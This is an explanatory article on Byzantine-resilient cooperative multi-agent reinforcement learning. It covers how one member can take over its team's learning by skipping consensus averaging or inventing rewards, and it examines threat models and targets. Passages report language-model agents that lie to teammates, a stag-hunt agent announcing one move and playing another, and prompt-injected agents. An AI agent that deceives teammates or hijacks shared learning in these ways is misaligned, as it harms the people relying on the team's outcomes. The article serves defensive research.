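# Defending cooperative multi-agent learning against a member that lies to its teammates and acts against them

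## How agents learn together without a coordinator

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, sensors or traffic controllers, learn by trial and error to raise a shared reward. In the decentralised version, each agent learns from its own observations and from messages exchanged with a few neighbours, without a central computer running the training. This only works as intended if every member follows the same learning algorithm. A member that departs from it, because someone has hijacked it or because its owner has other aims, can mislead its teammates with false messages and act in ways that make their task harder. Researchers have been working on defences since about 2020, and what those defences can achieve depends heavily on details of the learning algorithm they protect.

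### States, rewards and policies

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) simulates five robots on a six-by-six grid, each with its own target cell. At every step, each robot chooses an action, which is to move left, right, up or down, or to stay put. The state is everything that affects what happens next, in this case the positions of all five robots. Even this small grid gives 36⁵ states, about 60 million, and 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions (one action per robot). After each step, a robot receives a reward equal to minus its distance to its target in cells, minus one for every robot it is colliding with, so the best possible reward is zero.

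A robot's policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The policy is deliberately random, because a robot that always took the same action in a given state could never learn whether another action works better. Learning means changing the policy to increase long-run reward, which is usually measured by the discounted return, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot three cells from its target that walks straight there collects rewards of −2, −1 and then zeros, for a return of −2.9. If it idles for one step first, it collects −3, −2, −1 and then zeros, and the return drops to −5.61.

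The trouble is that a return only becomes known many steps after the action that caused it. A critic gets around this. It is an estimate $V(s)$ of the return to be expected from state $s$ if everyone carries on with the current policies. With a critic, the robot can judge a single step as soon as it has taken it, using the temporal-difference error (TD error):

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

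Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The first two terms are a new estimate of the return from $s$, based partly on what actually happened, and the last term is the old estimate. Suppose the critic's value is −4 for the position three cells out and −1 for the position two cells out. The robot steps closer and receives −2. The TD error is −2 + 0.9 × (−1) + 4 = 1.1, so the step went better than predicted. The robot then raises $V(s)$ and makes the action it took more likely in that state. Methods that do both are called actor-critic methods, where the actor is the policy.

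### Why there may be no central trainer

If a central controller collected the five robots' rewards and chose their actions, the team would amount to one robot with 3,125 actions, and ordinary single-agent methods would apply. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons not to rely on a central controller. In sensor networks or transport systems, one often doesn't exist or costs too much to install. Where one does exist, all communication runs through it, which limits the team's size and gives an attacker an obvious target.

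In a popular compromise, a central machine trains the agents, who then act on their own. But as Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, this requires the agents to hand over their rewards. They may not want to, because a reward function reveals its owner's goal. *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps rewards local to protect the privacy of each agent's goal.

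So each robot $i$ observes only its own reward $r^i$, while the team's goal is the discounted return of the team-average reward, $\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r^i$, where $N$ is the number of agents. No robot ever observes $\bar r$. (If all the robots had the same reward function, each could estimate the team's value function alone and would have no need to exchange anything.)

A robot that maximised only its own reward would sometimes work against the team. Suppose robot 1 is three cells from its target, and robots 2 and 3 are about to enter the cell it needs next. If robot 1 moves, it loses 2 in penalties for the two collisions, and its return is −4.9. If it waits a step, its return is −5.61, so its own reward favours moving. But if it moves, all three robots lose 2 each, a total of 6. If it waits, it loses about 2.7 compared with moving without a collision, and robots 2 and 3 lose 1 each,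 a total of about 4.7. The team does better if robot 1 waits, but robot 1's own reward does not reflect this.

### The consensus-based actor-critic method

In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the robots share what they have learned about rewards without sharing the rewards themselves. Each robot $i$ keeps three lists of parameters: $\theta^i$ for its policy $\pi^i$, $v^i$ for its critic $V(s; v^i)$, and $\lambda^i$ for a model $\bar r(s,a;\lambda^i)$ of the team-average reward in state $s$ under joint action $a$. The robots use parameters instead of a table because a table with 60 million states would be impractical to fill in. In the simplest case, the critic is linear, $V(s;v^i) = \phi(s)^\top v^i$, where $\phi(s)$ is a short list of features of the state, and the reward model is linear in features $f(s,a)$. All the robots use the same features because averaging their parameters would otherwise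 be meaningless.

The original version maximises the average reward per step and also keeps a running estimate of that average. Most later work on attacks uses discounted returns instead, as do the formulas below, which follow Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta's paper. One round, at time $t$, goes as follows.

**Local update.** Robot $i$ observes the new state $s_{t+1}$, the joint action $a_t$ and its own reward $r^i_{t+1}$, and corrects its critic and its reward model:

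$$\delta^i_t = r^i_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}; v^i_t) - V(s_t; v^i_t), \qquad \tilde v^i_t = v^i_t + \alpha_{v,t}\, \delta^i_t\, \nabla_v V(s_t; v^i_t)$$

$$\tilde\lambda^i_t = \lambda^i_t + \alpha_{v,t}\left[r^i_{t+1} - \bar r(s_t,a_t;\lambda^i_t)\right]\nabla_\lambda \bar r(s_t,a_t;\lambda^i_t)$$

The step size $\alpha_{v,t}$ is a small positive number that sets how far one observation moves the parameters. The gradients $\nabla_v$ and $\nabla_\lambda$ measure how the prediction changes with each parameter. For linear models, they are the feature lists $\phi(s_t)$ and $f(s_t,a_t)$. The tildes mark parameters that the robot has updated but not yet averaged.

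**Exchange and averaging.** The robot sends $\tilde v^i_t$ and $\tilde\lambda^i_t$ to its neighbours, meaning the robots it currently has a communication link with, and receives theirs. Then comes the consensus step:

$$v^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde v^j_t, \qquad \lambda^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda^j_t$$

The weight $c_t(i,j)$ is the share that robot $i$ gives to robot $j$'s parameters. Each robot's weights, including the weight on its own parameters, add up to one, and a weight is zero when the two robots have no link.

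**Policy update.** The robot adjusts its policy with an estimated team error $\Delta^i_t$, in which the modelled team-average reward replaces its own:

$$\Delta^i_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t;\lambda^i_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1};v^i_t) - V(s_t;v^i_t), \qquad \theta^i_{t+1} = \theta^i_t + \alpha_{\theta,t}\,\Delta^i_t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t;\theta^i_t)$$

The last gradient points towards making the action $a^i_t$ that the robot has just taken more probable, and $\alpha_{\theta,t}$ is the policy's step size. A positive team error pushes the policy in that direction and a negative one pushes it away. (The published pseudocode runs this update just before the exchange, with parameters from the previous round of averaging, which is why they carry the index $t$.)

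Each robot trains its critic on its private reward, although the critic is supposed to estimate the team's return. These local steps are biased on their own, but averaging removes the bias. Suppose the reward model has a single parameter, currently 0 for all five robots, and a single feature equal to 1. The robots receive rewards of −3, −1, −4, 0 and −2, and the step size is 0.1, so their updated parameters are −0.3, −0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.2. If every robot averages these with weights of one fifth, they all reach −0.2, the same value a central trainer would reach using the team-average reward of −2. The same holds for linear critics, because the TD error is then linear in both the reward and the parameters, so the mean of the five private updates is the update for the mean reward.

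On a sparser network, information takes several rounds to spread, and the choice of weights matters. Zhang and colleagues require the network to be connected on average and the weights given *to* each agent to also add up to one on average. Otherwise one robot's parameters could count for more than the others', and the common estimate would drift towards that robot's private reward. The Metropolis rule meets the condition on the weights using only local information. Two linked robots give each other the weight $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each keeps the remainder for itself. In a line of five robots, each end robot gives one third to its only neighbour and two thirds to itself.

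Each robot can update its policy without knowing the others' policies. The robots choose their actions independently given the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per robot. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^i$ leaves only robot $i$'s term. The robot also needs a good estimate of how much better the joint action was than usual for the whole team, which $\Delta^i_t$ provides.

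Zhang and colleagues proved that, with linear critics and reward models and fixed policies, every agent's parameters converge with probability one to the values that ordinary TD learning would reach if everyone could see all the rewards. The defence literature measures damage against the parameters reached without an adversary, which *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) calls the attack-free limit. When the policies change too, they must change more slowly than the critics, so that each critic's target stays nearly constant. The policies then settle close to a local optimum if the linear models fit well. One simulation used a step size of $1/t^{0.65}$ for the critic and $1/t^{0.85}$ for the policy, which makes the critic's step about four times as large after a thousand rounds. The convergence proof doesn't extend to neural networks, for which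 TD learning can fail to converge even with a single agent.

In that simulation, 20 agents with two actions each learned in a randomly generated world of 20 states, and reached the same long-run reward as a centralised version of the algorithm. In a second test, which used neural networks, ten agents had to reach ten landmarks without colliding. They did nearly as well as the centralised version but learned slightly more slowly, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is because information takes time to cross the network. These are small simulated tasks, and the comparison is with a centralised version of the same method, so the results are evidence that decentralisation reduces performance little, not that the method is especially strong. In Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta's grid, which also used neural networks, all five robots learned near-optimal policies within 200 training episodes when none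 of them was malicious.

Later work has kept the basic design. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) extends critic parameter sharing to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and Lee and Panagou's September 2026 paper starts from the same updates.

### What each robot observes

The method depends on a particular division between what is public and what is private.

| Quantity | Does robot $i$ observe it? | Role in the algorithm |
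| --- | --- | --- |
| Global state | Yes | Input to the critic, the reward model and the policy |
| Everyone's actions | Yes | Input to the reward model |
| Its own reward | Yes | Corrects the critic and the reward model |
| Its neighbours' parameters $\tilde v^j_t$, $\tilde\lambda^j_t$ | Yes | Enter the consensus step |
| The others' rewards | No | Reach it only through the parameters |
| The team-average reward | No | $\bar r(s,a;\lambda^i)$ stands in for it |
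| The others' policies | No | None |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Figura and colleagues note that the robots can do without observing one another's actions if the reward model depends on the state alone. In the grid world it can, because distances and collisions follow from the positions. Rewards are also less private than the design suggests. In their paper on resilient consensus, Figura and colleagues show that once a robot and its neighbour hold the same parameters, the robot can work out the neighbour's estimation error exactly from the next message, because it already knows the starting point, the features and the step size. Adding back the predicted reward then gives the neighbour's actual reward for that step. This assumes that the neighbour computed its message honestly.

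The limitation in the last row is much harder to get around. A robot sees that its neighbour went left, but not whether the neighbour had a 51% or a 99% chance of going left. Estimating that chance by counting how often the neighbour goes left in each state would take an enormous number of visits when there are 60 million states, and the neighbour's policy keeps changing during the count. This does no harm as long as everyone cooperates, because the updates don't use the missing probabilities.

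### Where a malicious member enters

A malicious member, or adversary, can interfere with this loop through the messages it sends and the actions it takes. Figura and colleagues allow for both by defining a Byzantine agent as one that may send anything to anyone and follow any policy.

The message channel consists of the parameters $\tilde v^j_t$ and $\tilde\lambda^j_t$ that robots send their neighbours. Robot 5 can send values unrelated to its rewards, and its neighbours will average them in like any others. The false values then enter the neighbours' critics and reward models, spread to robots that robot 5 has no link with, and distort the team error $\Delta^i_t$ used to update every robot's policy. Zhang and colleagues listed robustness against malicious attacks as an advantage of having no controller, but Figura and colleagues later proved that a single member who skips the averaging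 can make the whole team pursue that member's objective. A message affects a robot only when the robot includes it in its own average, which it can choose to compute differently.

The action channel is the adversary's part of the joint action, $a^j_t$, which affects the next state and every robot's reward. Suppose robot 5 sends honest parameters but parks on robot 2's target. Robot 2 can move onto the target and lose 1 for the collision, or stop one cell short and lose 1 for the distance. Either way, its best reward is −1 a step instead of 0, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ lowers its discounted return by 10 if robot 5 never moves. Robot 2's measurements are all correct, and its critic will converge to values that are accurate for a floor with robot 5 parked on that target. Changing how robot 2 averages the messages it receives wouldn't move robot 5 off the target.

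## Stating what the adversary can do and what counts as success

Whether the other four robots can cope with robot 5 depends on what robot 5 can do and what counts as coping, so a designer has to define both before choosing a defence. Researchers define them differently, and a guarantee that holds for one threat and one definition of success may not hold for another.

### Three threat models

The broadest threat in this literature is the Byzantine agent, which can send any message and follow any policy. The term comes from a classic problem in distributed computing, in which generals must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. In Figura and colleagues' definition, a Byzantine agent can also send different messages to different neighbours. For example, robot 5 could tell robot 1 that the team is doing well and robot 2 that it is doing badly, while parking anywhere.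 The cooperative robots don't know which members are Byzantine or how many there are, and Figura and colleagues assume that they can't find out during training. The cooperative robots also don't know the Byzantine agents' goals.

The definition alone is too broad to prove anything about, because messages are useless if every neighbour might be lying. Figura and colleagues therefore assume at most H Byzantine agents, with H chosen in advance. Their convergence proof also assumes that each Byzantine agent's policy eventually stops changing and, until then, changes more slowly than the critics do. This assumption restricts the action channel, although the definition allows any policy.

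Lee and Panagou consider only attacks on messages in transit. At every step, the robots send their parameters to their neighbours and then, in a second round, forward the messages they have just received. An edge attack alters or drops what one robot sends another in one of these rounds. The attacker can hit at most F transmissions per step across both rounds, but can choose different ones at each step. Every robot still computes its parameters honestly and acts as the algorithm prescribes. Lee and Panagou acknowledge that this attack is weaker than a Byzantine agent, and they adopt it because finding the exact optimal values is generally impossible when agents are Byzantine.

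The edge attack models a jammed or spoofed radio link well but a hijacked robot poorly. When an attacker alters a message in transit, a correct version exists, and another robot may have received it. If robot 5 invents its rewards and sends the same false parameters to everyone, there is no correct version to recover. The two limits also differ because F counts corrupted transmissions and H counts Byzantine robots. In a fully connected team of five, robot 5 makes four transmissions in each round, so an attacker who controls its transmitter can corrupt eight transmissions per step. That requires F = 8, while a Byzantine robot 5 requires only H = 1.

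The third model has no messages. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) considers a team whose joint action comes from a single central policy. A fixed subset of the agents is compromised. These agents see the planned joint action and can replace their own part of it. If the plan is $(a^1, a^2, a^3, a^4, a^5)$ and robot 5 is compromised, the environment receives $(a^1, a^2, a^3, a^4, u)$, where $u$ is any action available to robot 5. The compromised agents can do this at every step and can base $u$ on everything that has happened so far, but they must choose it before the next reward and state are known. The team sees its own plan, the reward and the new state, but it doesn't see the joint action that was carried out or know which agents are compromised.

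Sun and Wang have in mind failures during deployment, such as a malfunction or a language-model agent hijacked through prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text it reads). The team is still learning during deployment. In the grid world, the robots' new positions would usually reveal that robot 5 had not moved as planned. The secrecy matters more when outcomes are random or when the state doesn't record who did what.

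It also matters whether the attacker sees its teammates' plan before acting. Suppose two robots score a point if they both go through the same door, there are two doors, and robot 2 is compromised. An attacker who sees which door robot 1 plans to use (Sun and Wang's "insider") sends robot 2 through the other one, and the team never scores. A "blind" attacker may know robot 1's policy but not which door it will choose this time. If robot 1 tosses a coin to choose, the team scores half the time whatever robot 2 does. Randomising can therefore be essential against a blind attacker, but Sun and Wang prove that the team never needs it to get the best guarantee against an insider.

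| | Byzantine agent | Edge attack | Action overwrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | Messages and actions | Messages only | Actions only |
| Limit on the attack | At most H agents | At most F transmissions per step | One fixed set of agents |
| Defenders observe | State, everyone's actions, own reward, neighbours' messages | The same, plus forwarded copies of messages | State, planned joint action, team reward |
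| Defenders don't observe | Who is Byzantine, others' policies and rewards | Which transmissions are false, others' policies and rewards | Who is compromised, the replacement, the executed joint action |
| When | Training | Training | Deployment, with learning still under way |

*BARD-MARL* (2026) studies traffic signals whose controllers exchange information with their neighbours. The attack corrupts what a hidden subset of controllers observe, what they do, or both, and begins only during evaluation. The defender must give every controller a suspicion score and flag the most suspicious, so that the system can cut their communication links. That would stop a corrupted controller from misleading its neighbours, but its own traffic light would still show the wrong phase.

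### Three targets

Suppose robot 1 has to cross the floor, either through a short corridor or by a longer way round. Robot 5 can keep clear or block the corridor. The team's return for one crossing is as follows (blocking costs the team something even on the long route, because robot 5 is neglecting its own work):

| | Robot 5 keeps clear | Robot 5 blocks the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short corridor | 10 | 0 |
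| Long way round | 6 | 4 |

With no adversary, robot 1 takes the corridor and the team gets 10. The most ambitious target is to do equally well under attack. Lee and Panagou aim for every agent's critic, reward model and policy to converge, with probability one, to the limit they would reach without an attack.

This goal is sensible when the attacker can only alter messages, because all the robots still act cooperatively and the world they are learning about hasn't changed. It is the wrong goal if robot 5 is blocking the corridor, because a critic that converged to its attack-free values would predict a return of 10 from a route that is worth 0. Even when a defence reaches the attack-free limit exactly, the team may not be especially good at its task, because the limit depends on the learning algorithm. For the actor-critic method, it is at best close to a local optimum.

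Figura and colleagues instead aim for the best policy the cooperative agents can follow given what the adversary does:

$$\pi^+_* = \arg\max_{\pi^+} J^+(\pi^+, \pi^-), \qquad J^+(\pi^+,\pi^-) = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+} J^i(\pi^+,\pi^-)$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the joint policy of the $N^+$ cooperative agents, which make up the set $\mathcal N^+$, and $\pi^-$ is the joint policy of the Byzantine agents. $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted return. The average leaves out the Byzantine agents' rewards, so in the grid it covers four of the five robots.

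If robot 5 blocks the corridor on one crossing in five, the corridor gives robot 1 an average return of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the long way round gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, so robot 1 should take the corridor. If robot 5 always blocks the corridor, robot 1 should take the long way round, for a return of 4.

In the second case, an algorithm that learns to take the long way round has met the target, although the team gets 4 instead of 10. The maximisation is only over $\pi^+$, so the target already allows for any harm $\pi^-$ does. When robot 5 parks on robot 2's target, robot 2 loses 10 in discounted return even with the best possible policy, and this loss does not count as a failure. If the team is rewarded only for moving a box that needs all five robots to push it, and robot 5 never pushes, every policy of the other four gives the same return, so even an untrained team would meet the target.

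*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which language-model agents repeatedly played a stag hunt. In this game, the highest payoff requires every player to hunt the stag, but a player who doesn't trust the others can hunt hare instead. One agent always announced "stag" and always played "hare". Nearly all the other agents hunted the stag in the first round. From the second round on, they noted the mismatch in their written reasoning, and cooperation dropped sharply. Noticing the lie could not restore coordination, because the group needed the liar's help to catch the stag. The best policy against such an opponent is to hunt hare from the start. A group that learned this policy would fully meet Figura and colleagues' target even though it would never catch a stag.

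The target is still a reasonable one for work on messages. Figura and colleagues describe resilient learning as solving this maximisation, at least approximately, while the Byzantine agents try to convince the others that the team has a different objective. A defence that does this has stopped the lies from doing damage, and a message filter can't be expected to do more. But the result depends on the particular $\pi^-$ the team faced. If robot 5 goes from blocking one crossing in five to blocking all of them, the policy that was earning 8 earns 0 until robot 1 learns to go the other way.

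The third target, Sun and Wang's security value, removes this dependence on what the adversary happens to do. For each team policy $\pi$, they take the lowest expected return that the compromised agents could inflict, and then look for the policy with the highest such minimum:

$$W(\pi) = \inf_{q}\ \mathbb E^{\pi,q}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad v^\star = \sup_{\pi} W(\pi)$$

Here $q$ is the compromised agents' rule for replacing actions, and the sum runs over one episode of fixed length. In the example, the corridor guarantees 0 and the long way round guarantees 4, so $v^\star = 4$. The minimum covers only what the actually compromised agents could do. If only robot 5 is compromised, the policy doesn't have to guard against robot 3, although the team doesn't know that robot 5 is the only one.

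Against a robot 5 that blocks one crossing in five, the policy with the best guarantee earns 5.6, when the team could have earned 8. If all three targets use the same reward function and the team finds the true optimum in each case, the best return is highest without an adversary (10 here), because the designer can choose everyone's actions. The next highest is the best return against a given opponent (8), where the designer chooses only the cooperative agents' actions. The security value (4) is the lowest, because it assumes the worst opponent for whichever policy the team picks. Ties are possible, but the order can't reverse.

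The security value also changes how one should measure progress. Suppose robot 1 takes the corridor 100 times and robot 5 happens never to block it. The team earns 1,000, far above the 400 that the best guarantee would promise. Sun and Wang call the shortfall between the promised return and the expected return under the attack that actually took place the return regret, and here it is −600. Their preferred measure is the security regret, which replaces the second quantity with what each policy guarantees:

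$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[v^\star - W(\pi_k)\right]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. Since the corridor guarantees nothing, the security regret is 100 × (4 − 0) = 400. A team with excellent results can thus be completely exposed, and Sun and Wang prove that its own observations won't always reveal this.

### Adversaries to test against

A proof about Byzantine agents has to cover every possible lie, but a simulation can include only a few. Figura and colleagues use three types of adversary, with one adversary in each team of five.

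The greedy adversary tries to maximise only its own reward. It sends its parameters to the other agents but doesn't average theirs into its own, so its critic and reward model track its private reward instead of the team's. The faulty adversary never updates the parameters it sends, but it keeps adjusting its policy using its own rewards and its useless critic. The strategic adversary tries to maximise its own return and minimise everyone else's. It keeps an accurate private critic to guide its policy, and trains a second critic and a reward model on the negative of the cooperative agents' mean reward. It sends the other agents only the second critic and the reward model.

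The differences show up in the one-parameter reward model from the previous section. The five rewards were −3, −1, −4, 0 and −2, every parameter started at 0, and the step size was 0.1. Suppose robot 3 is the adversary and the rewards stay the same from step to step.

| Robot 3's behaviour | First message | Second message | Later messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | −0.4 | −0.76 | Approach −4, its own reward |
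| Faulty | 0 | 0 | Stay at 0 |
| Strategic | 0.15 | 0.285 | Approach 1.5, the negative of the others' mean reward |

An honest robot 3 would also have sent −0.4 first. If all the robots averaged with equal weights, it would then have sent −0.58. The greedy adversary's first message is identical to an honest one, and its second could easily pass for honest, since robots with different rewards are supposed to send different numbers. The strategic adversary's messages have the wrong sign from the start.

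Figura and colleagues' faulty adversary, which skips the updates altogether, needn't be malicious, since a crashed program could behave the same way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which studies teams of language-model agents, counts both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation as Byzantine, and notes that the reliable agents can't tell them apart. Its "faulty" agents, by contrast, follow the protocol but make mistakes.

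Of these tests, the strategic adversary requires the attacker to know the most. Figura and colleagues give it global knowledge of the problem, including the rewards that the cooperative agents keep private. This is useful for a stress test, but real attackers may know much less. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers attacks on already trained teams, ranks three kinds of attacker access from the easiest to the hardest to justify assuming: the agents' observations, observations paired with actions, and the weights of the agents' policies. A defence that survives an attacker with global knowledge has passed a harder test than one that survives random noise, although even this attacker tries only one of the many strategies open to it.

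All three adversaries also mainly test the message channel. Each adjusts its actions to raise its own return, and robots in the grid world affect one another's rewards only by colliding. The adversary also loses a point in a collision, so a well-trained one has reason to go to its own target and avoid the other robots. None of the three is designed to send honest parameters while parking on another robot's target, as robot 5 did to robot 2.

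## How one member's messages can take over the team's learning

The greedy adversary can take over the whole team's learning just by ignoring its neighbours' parameters. It follows the rest of the algorithm, which makes it look like the mildest of the three adversaries.

### Why averaging is fragile

Suppose three agents each hold a single number. Two of them start at 0 and, in every round, replace their number with the average of all three. The third always sends 10. After one round the first two hold (0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.33, and after the next three rounds they hold 5.56, 7.04 and 8.02. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap, so their numbers converge to 10. If the third agent also started at 10 but averaged like the others, all three would reach 3.33 after one round and stay there.

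The other two agents give the third agent's message a weight of only one third, whether or not it averages. But an agent that averages adds its starting value to the pool once, while one that doesn't average adds it again every round, so the other starting values fade. The weights then break the consensus-based method's balance condition, which requires the weights given to each agent to add up to one. The third agent gives itself a weight of 1 and receives one third from each of the others, for a total of 5/3, while the other two receive 2/3 each.

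A larger team delays the adversary's takeover but doesn't prevent it. In a fully connected team of $N$ with equal weights, the gap between the other members' values and the adversary's is multiplied by $(N-1)/N$ each round. It falls below 10% of its starting size after 6 rounds in a team of three, 11 in a team of five, and 230 in a team of a hundred.

Honest agents also learn from their own data, but this protects them less as the step size shrinks. In the one-parameter reward model from earlier, the five rewards were −3, −1, −4, 0 and −2, and the correct team estimate was −2. Suppose robot 3 skips the averaging and its parameter has reached −4, its own reward. The other four keep averaging and correcting their estimates towards their own rewards. They settle at −3.29 with a step size of 0.1 and at −3.90 with a step size of 0.01, because smaller steps weaken the corrections but not the averaging.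 As the step size goes to zero, their estimates approach −4. The convergence proofs need step sizes that shrink to zero so that random variation in the rewards eventually stops moving the estimates, but this also removes the honest robots' resistance to robot 3.

Sundaram and Gharesifard had already proved a similar result in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (2016) for a related problem, in which agents look for the value that minimises the sum of their private cost functions. If one agent holds its value fixed, all the others converge to that value, even though they keep taking steps to reduce their own costs.

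Forcing every robot to average wouldn't solve the problem either. Robot 3 could follow the algorithm exactly but pretend that its reward is −14 instead of −4. The mean of the five rewards would then be −4, and the team would converge to the same wrong estimate. Even without knowing the others' rewards, robot 3 could multiply its own by 1,000, and the other four would then hardly affect the mean. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that no distributed algorithm can always find the optimum when everyone is honest and also withstand carefully crafted attacks. An algorithm that takes every honest agent's costs fully into account will also take full account of costs that an adversary has made up.

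### The takeover theorem

Figura and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper on adversarial attacks that the full actor-critic method fails in the same way. Their adversary is the greedy robot, $j$, which sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. It skips the consensus step, which is equivalent to giving its own parameters a weight of 1.

Suppose first that all the policies stay fixed. The theorem is that, with probability one, every robot's reward model converges to the same parameters $\lambda_\theta$ and every robot's critic to the same parameters $v_\theta$. These are the unique solutions of

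$$F^\top D^{s,a}_\theta\left(\hat R^j - F\lambda_\theta\right) = 0$$

$$\Phi^\top D^{s}_\theta\left(\hat R^j_\theta + \gamma P_\theta \Phi v_\theta - \Phi v_\theta\right) = 0$$

The matrix $F$ has one row of features $f(s,a)$ for each combination of state and joint action, and $\Phi$ has one row of features $\phi(s)$ for each state. $D^{s,a}_\theta$ and $D^s_\theta$ weight these rows by how often the corresponding combinations and states occur under the current policies, and $P_\theta$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. $\hat R^j$ lists the adversary's average reward for each combination of state and joint action, and $\hat R^j_\theta$ lists it for each state.

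The first equation makes $F\lambda_\theta$ the best linear fit to the adversary's reward, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Under the second, the TD error no longer changes the parameters on average, which is the usual condition for a critic that has finished learning. The attack-free limit solves the same two equations with the team-average reward in place of the adversary's. The honest robots' estimates therefore end up agreeing with one another, fitting some reward well and no longer changing, which would normally be signs that learning had succeeded.

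The proof rests on three lemmas:

1. All the parameters stay bounded. Each local update pulls the parameters back if they grow too large, which for the critic depends on the discount factor being below one.
2. The adversary's parameters converge to $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$. The adversary uses nobody else's messages, so it is simply a single agent learning to predict its own reward, and the ordinary theory of TD learning applies.
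3. The differences between the robots' parameters vanish. Averaging keeps shrinking the differences, while the local updates that create them get smaller and smaller.

If one robot heads for a fixed point regardless of what the others do, and all the robots end up agreeing, they must all end up at that point.

When the robots also learn their policies, each honest robot updates its own with the team error $\Delta^i_t$, which it now computes from the adversary's reward model and critic. An action that was better than expected for the adversary becomes more likely, regardless of its effect on the team. Figura and colleagues conclude that the policies converge to a local maximum of the adversary's objective, apart from errors due to the linear models.

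This result relies on several assumptions. There is exactly one adversary with a well-defined objective, and the network is connected on average. The reward model and the critic are linear in features that don't duplicate one another. Rewards are bounded, every action always has some chance of being chosen, the robots keep revisiting every state, and the policies change more slowly than the critics.

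The exact conclusion depends on there being only one adversary. If two agents refused to average and sent 10 and −2 forever, honest agents that weighted everyone equally would settle at 4, a value that neither adversary wanted, though the team would still have lost control of its estimate. The theorem's narrow assumptions limit it less than they would limit a proof that some defence works, because one successful attack is enough to show that an algorithm is fragile. Figura and colleagues make this point about their own choice of attack. In September 2026, Lee and Panagou still treated the standard algorithm as vulnerable for this reason.

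The adversary can invent a reward that is high whenever its teammates do badly, and the theorem applies to it just as it would to a real reward. In their later paper on resilient consensus, Figura and colleagues therefore describe the team as maximising an arbitrary objective proposed by a single agent.

### The five-robot experiment

In their 2021 paper, Figura and colleagues simulated the five-robot grid world described earlier, with robot 1 as the adversary. Every robot could communicate with every other, and each honest robot gave each of the five sets of parameters a weight of one fifth. They ran the training twice, once with the adversary and once without it, for 200 episodes each time. Each episode began with the robots in random positions and ended when they reached their targets or after 1,000 steps.

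Under attack, robot 1 still learned a near-optimal policy, but the other four did much worse than in the run without an adversary. In the published snapshot of final positions after training, only the adversary has reached its target. The reward model converged in both runs, though more slowly under attack. Figura and colleagues report the returns only as plotted curves, without exact numbers for the loss.

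The result makes sense because the honest robots were learning to maximise robot 1's reward, which gave them a reason to stay out of robot 1's way but no reason to go to their own targets. The adversary in this run made the others indifferent to their own jobs but didn't turn them into saboteurs.

The experiment used neural networks with two hidden layers for the policies, critics and reward models, instead of the theorem's linear models. The result suggests that the takeover doesn't depend on linearity, but one small task can't establish this in general. No run had robot 1 act selfishly while sending honest parameters, so the experiment doesn't strictly separate the effect of its messages from the effect of its actions. Still, the messages probably caused most of the damage, because a robot that goes to its own target and stays there can't physically keep four others from reaching theirs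 on a floor of 36 cells.

### False messages during a task

The messages discussed so far are parameters that agents exchange while learning. Many teams also communicate while carrying out a task. A car approaching a junction, for example, may tell other cars what it sees. In the simplest version, the agents send their raw observations. In other versions, they learn what to send the same way they learn how to act, and a message is a signal or a list of numbers that the recipient's neural network uses to choose an action.

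A false message of this kind changes the recipient's immediate behavior. If training is over, the message doesn't change the recipient's policy, so the recipient returns to normal once the false messages stop, although it may have crashed by then. If a team has averaged in false parameters, the damage remains in its policies, and the team would have to learn them again.

Early work showed that such attacks were possible. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team, froze its policies and replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. This agent got no reward for lying or for harming the others. In one task, 16 agents had to reach assigned cells without sharing a cell. The cooperative agents' average return was 29.1 before the replacement, 28.0 with a selfish agent that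 couldn't send messages and 8.9 with one that could, so almost all the harm came from the messages. In another task, six agents earned rewards by being the first to visit each cell of a floor. The return fell from 67.1 to 58.6 without the selfish agent's messages and to 45.6 with them, so selfish behaviour did some harm by itself in this task.

Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a separate network to translate the messages back into observations. The translations showed that the cooperative agents' messages were truthful and the selfish agent's were false. When they divided the floor so that the selfish agent had nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference. When the cooperative agents resumed training alongside the selfish agent, their return in the first task recovered to 27.1.

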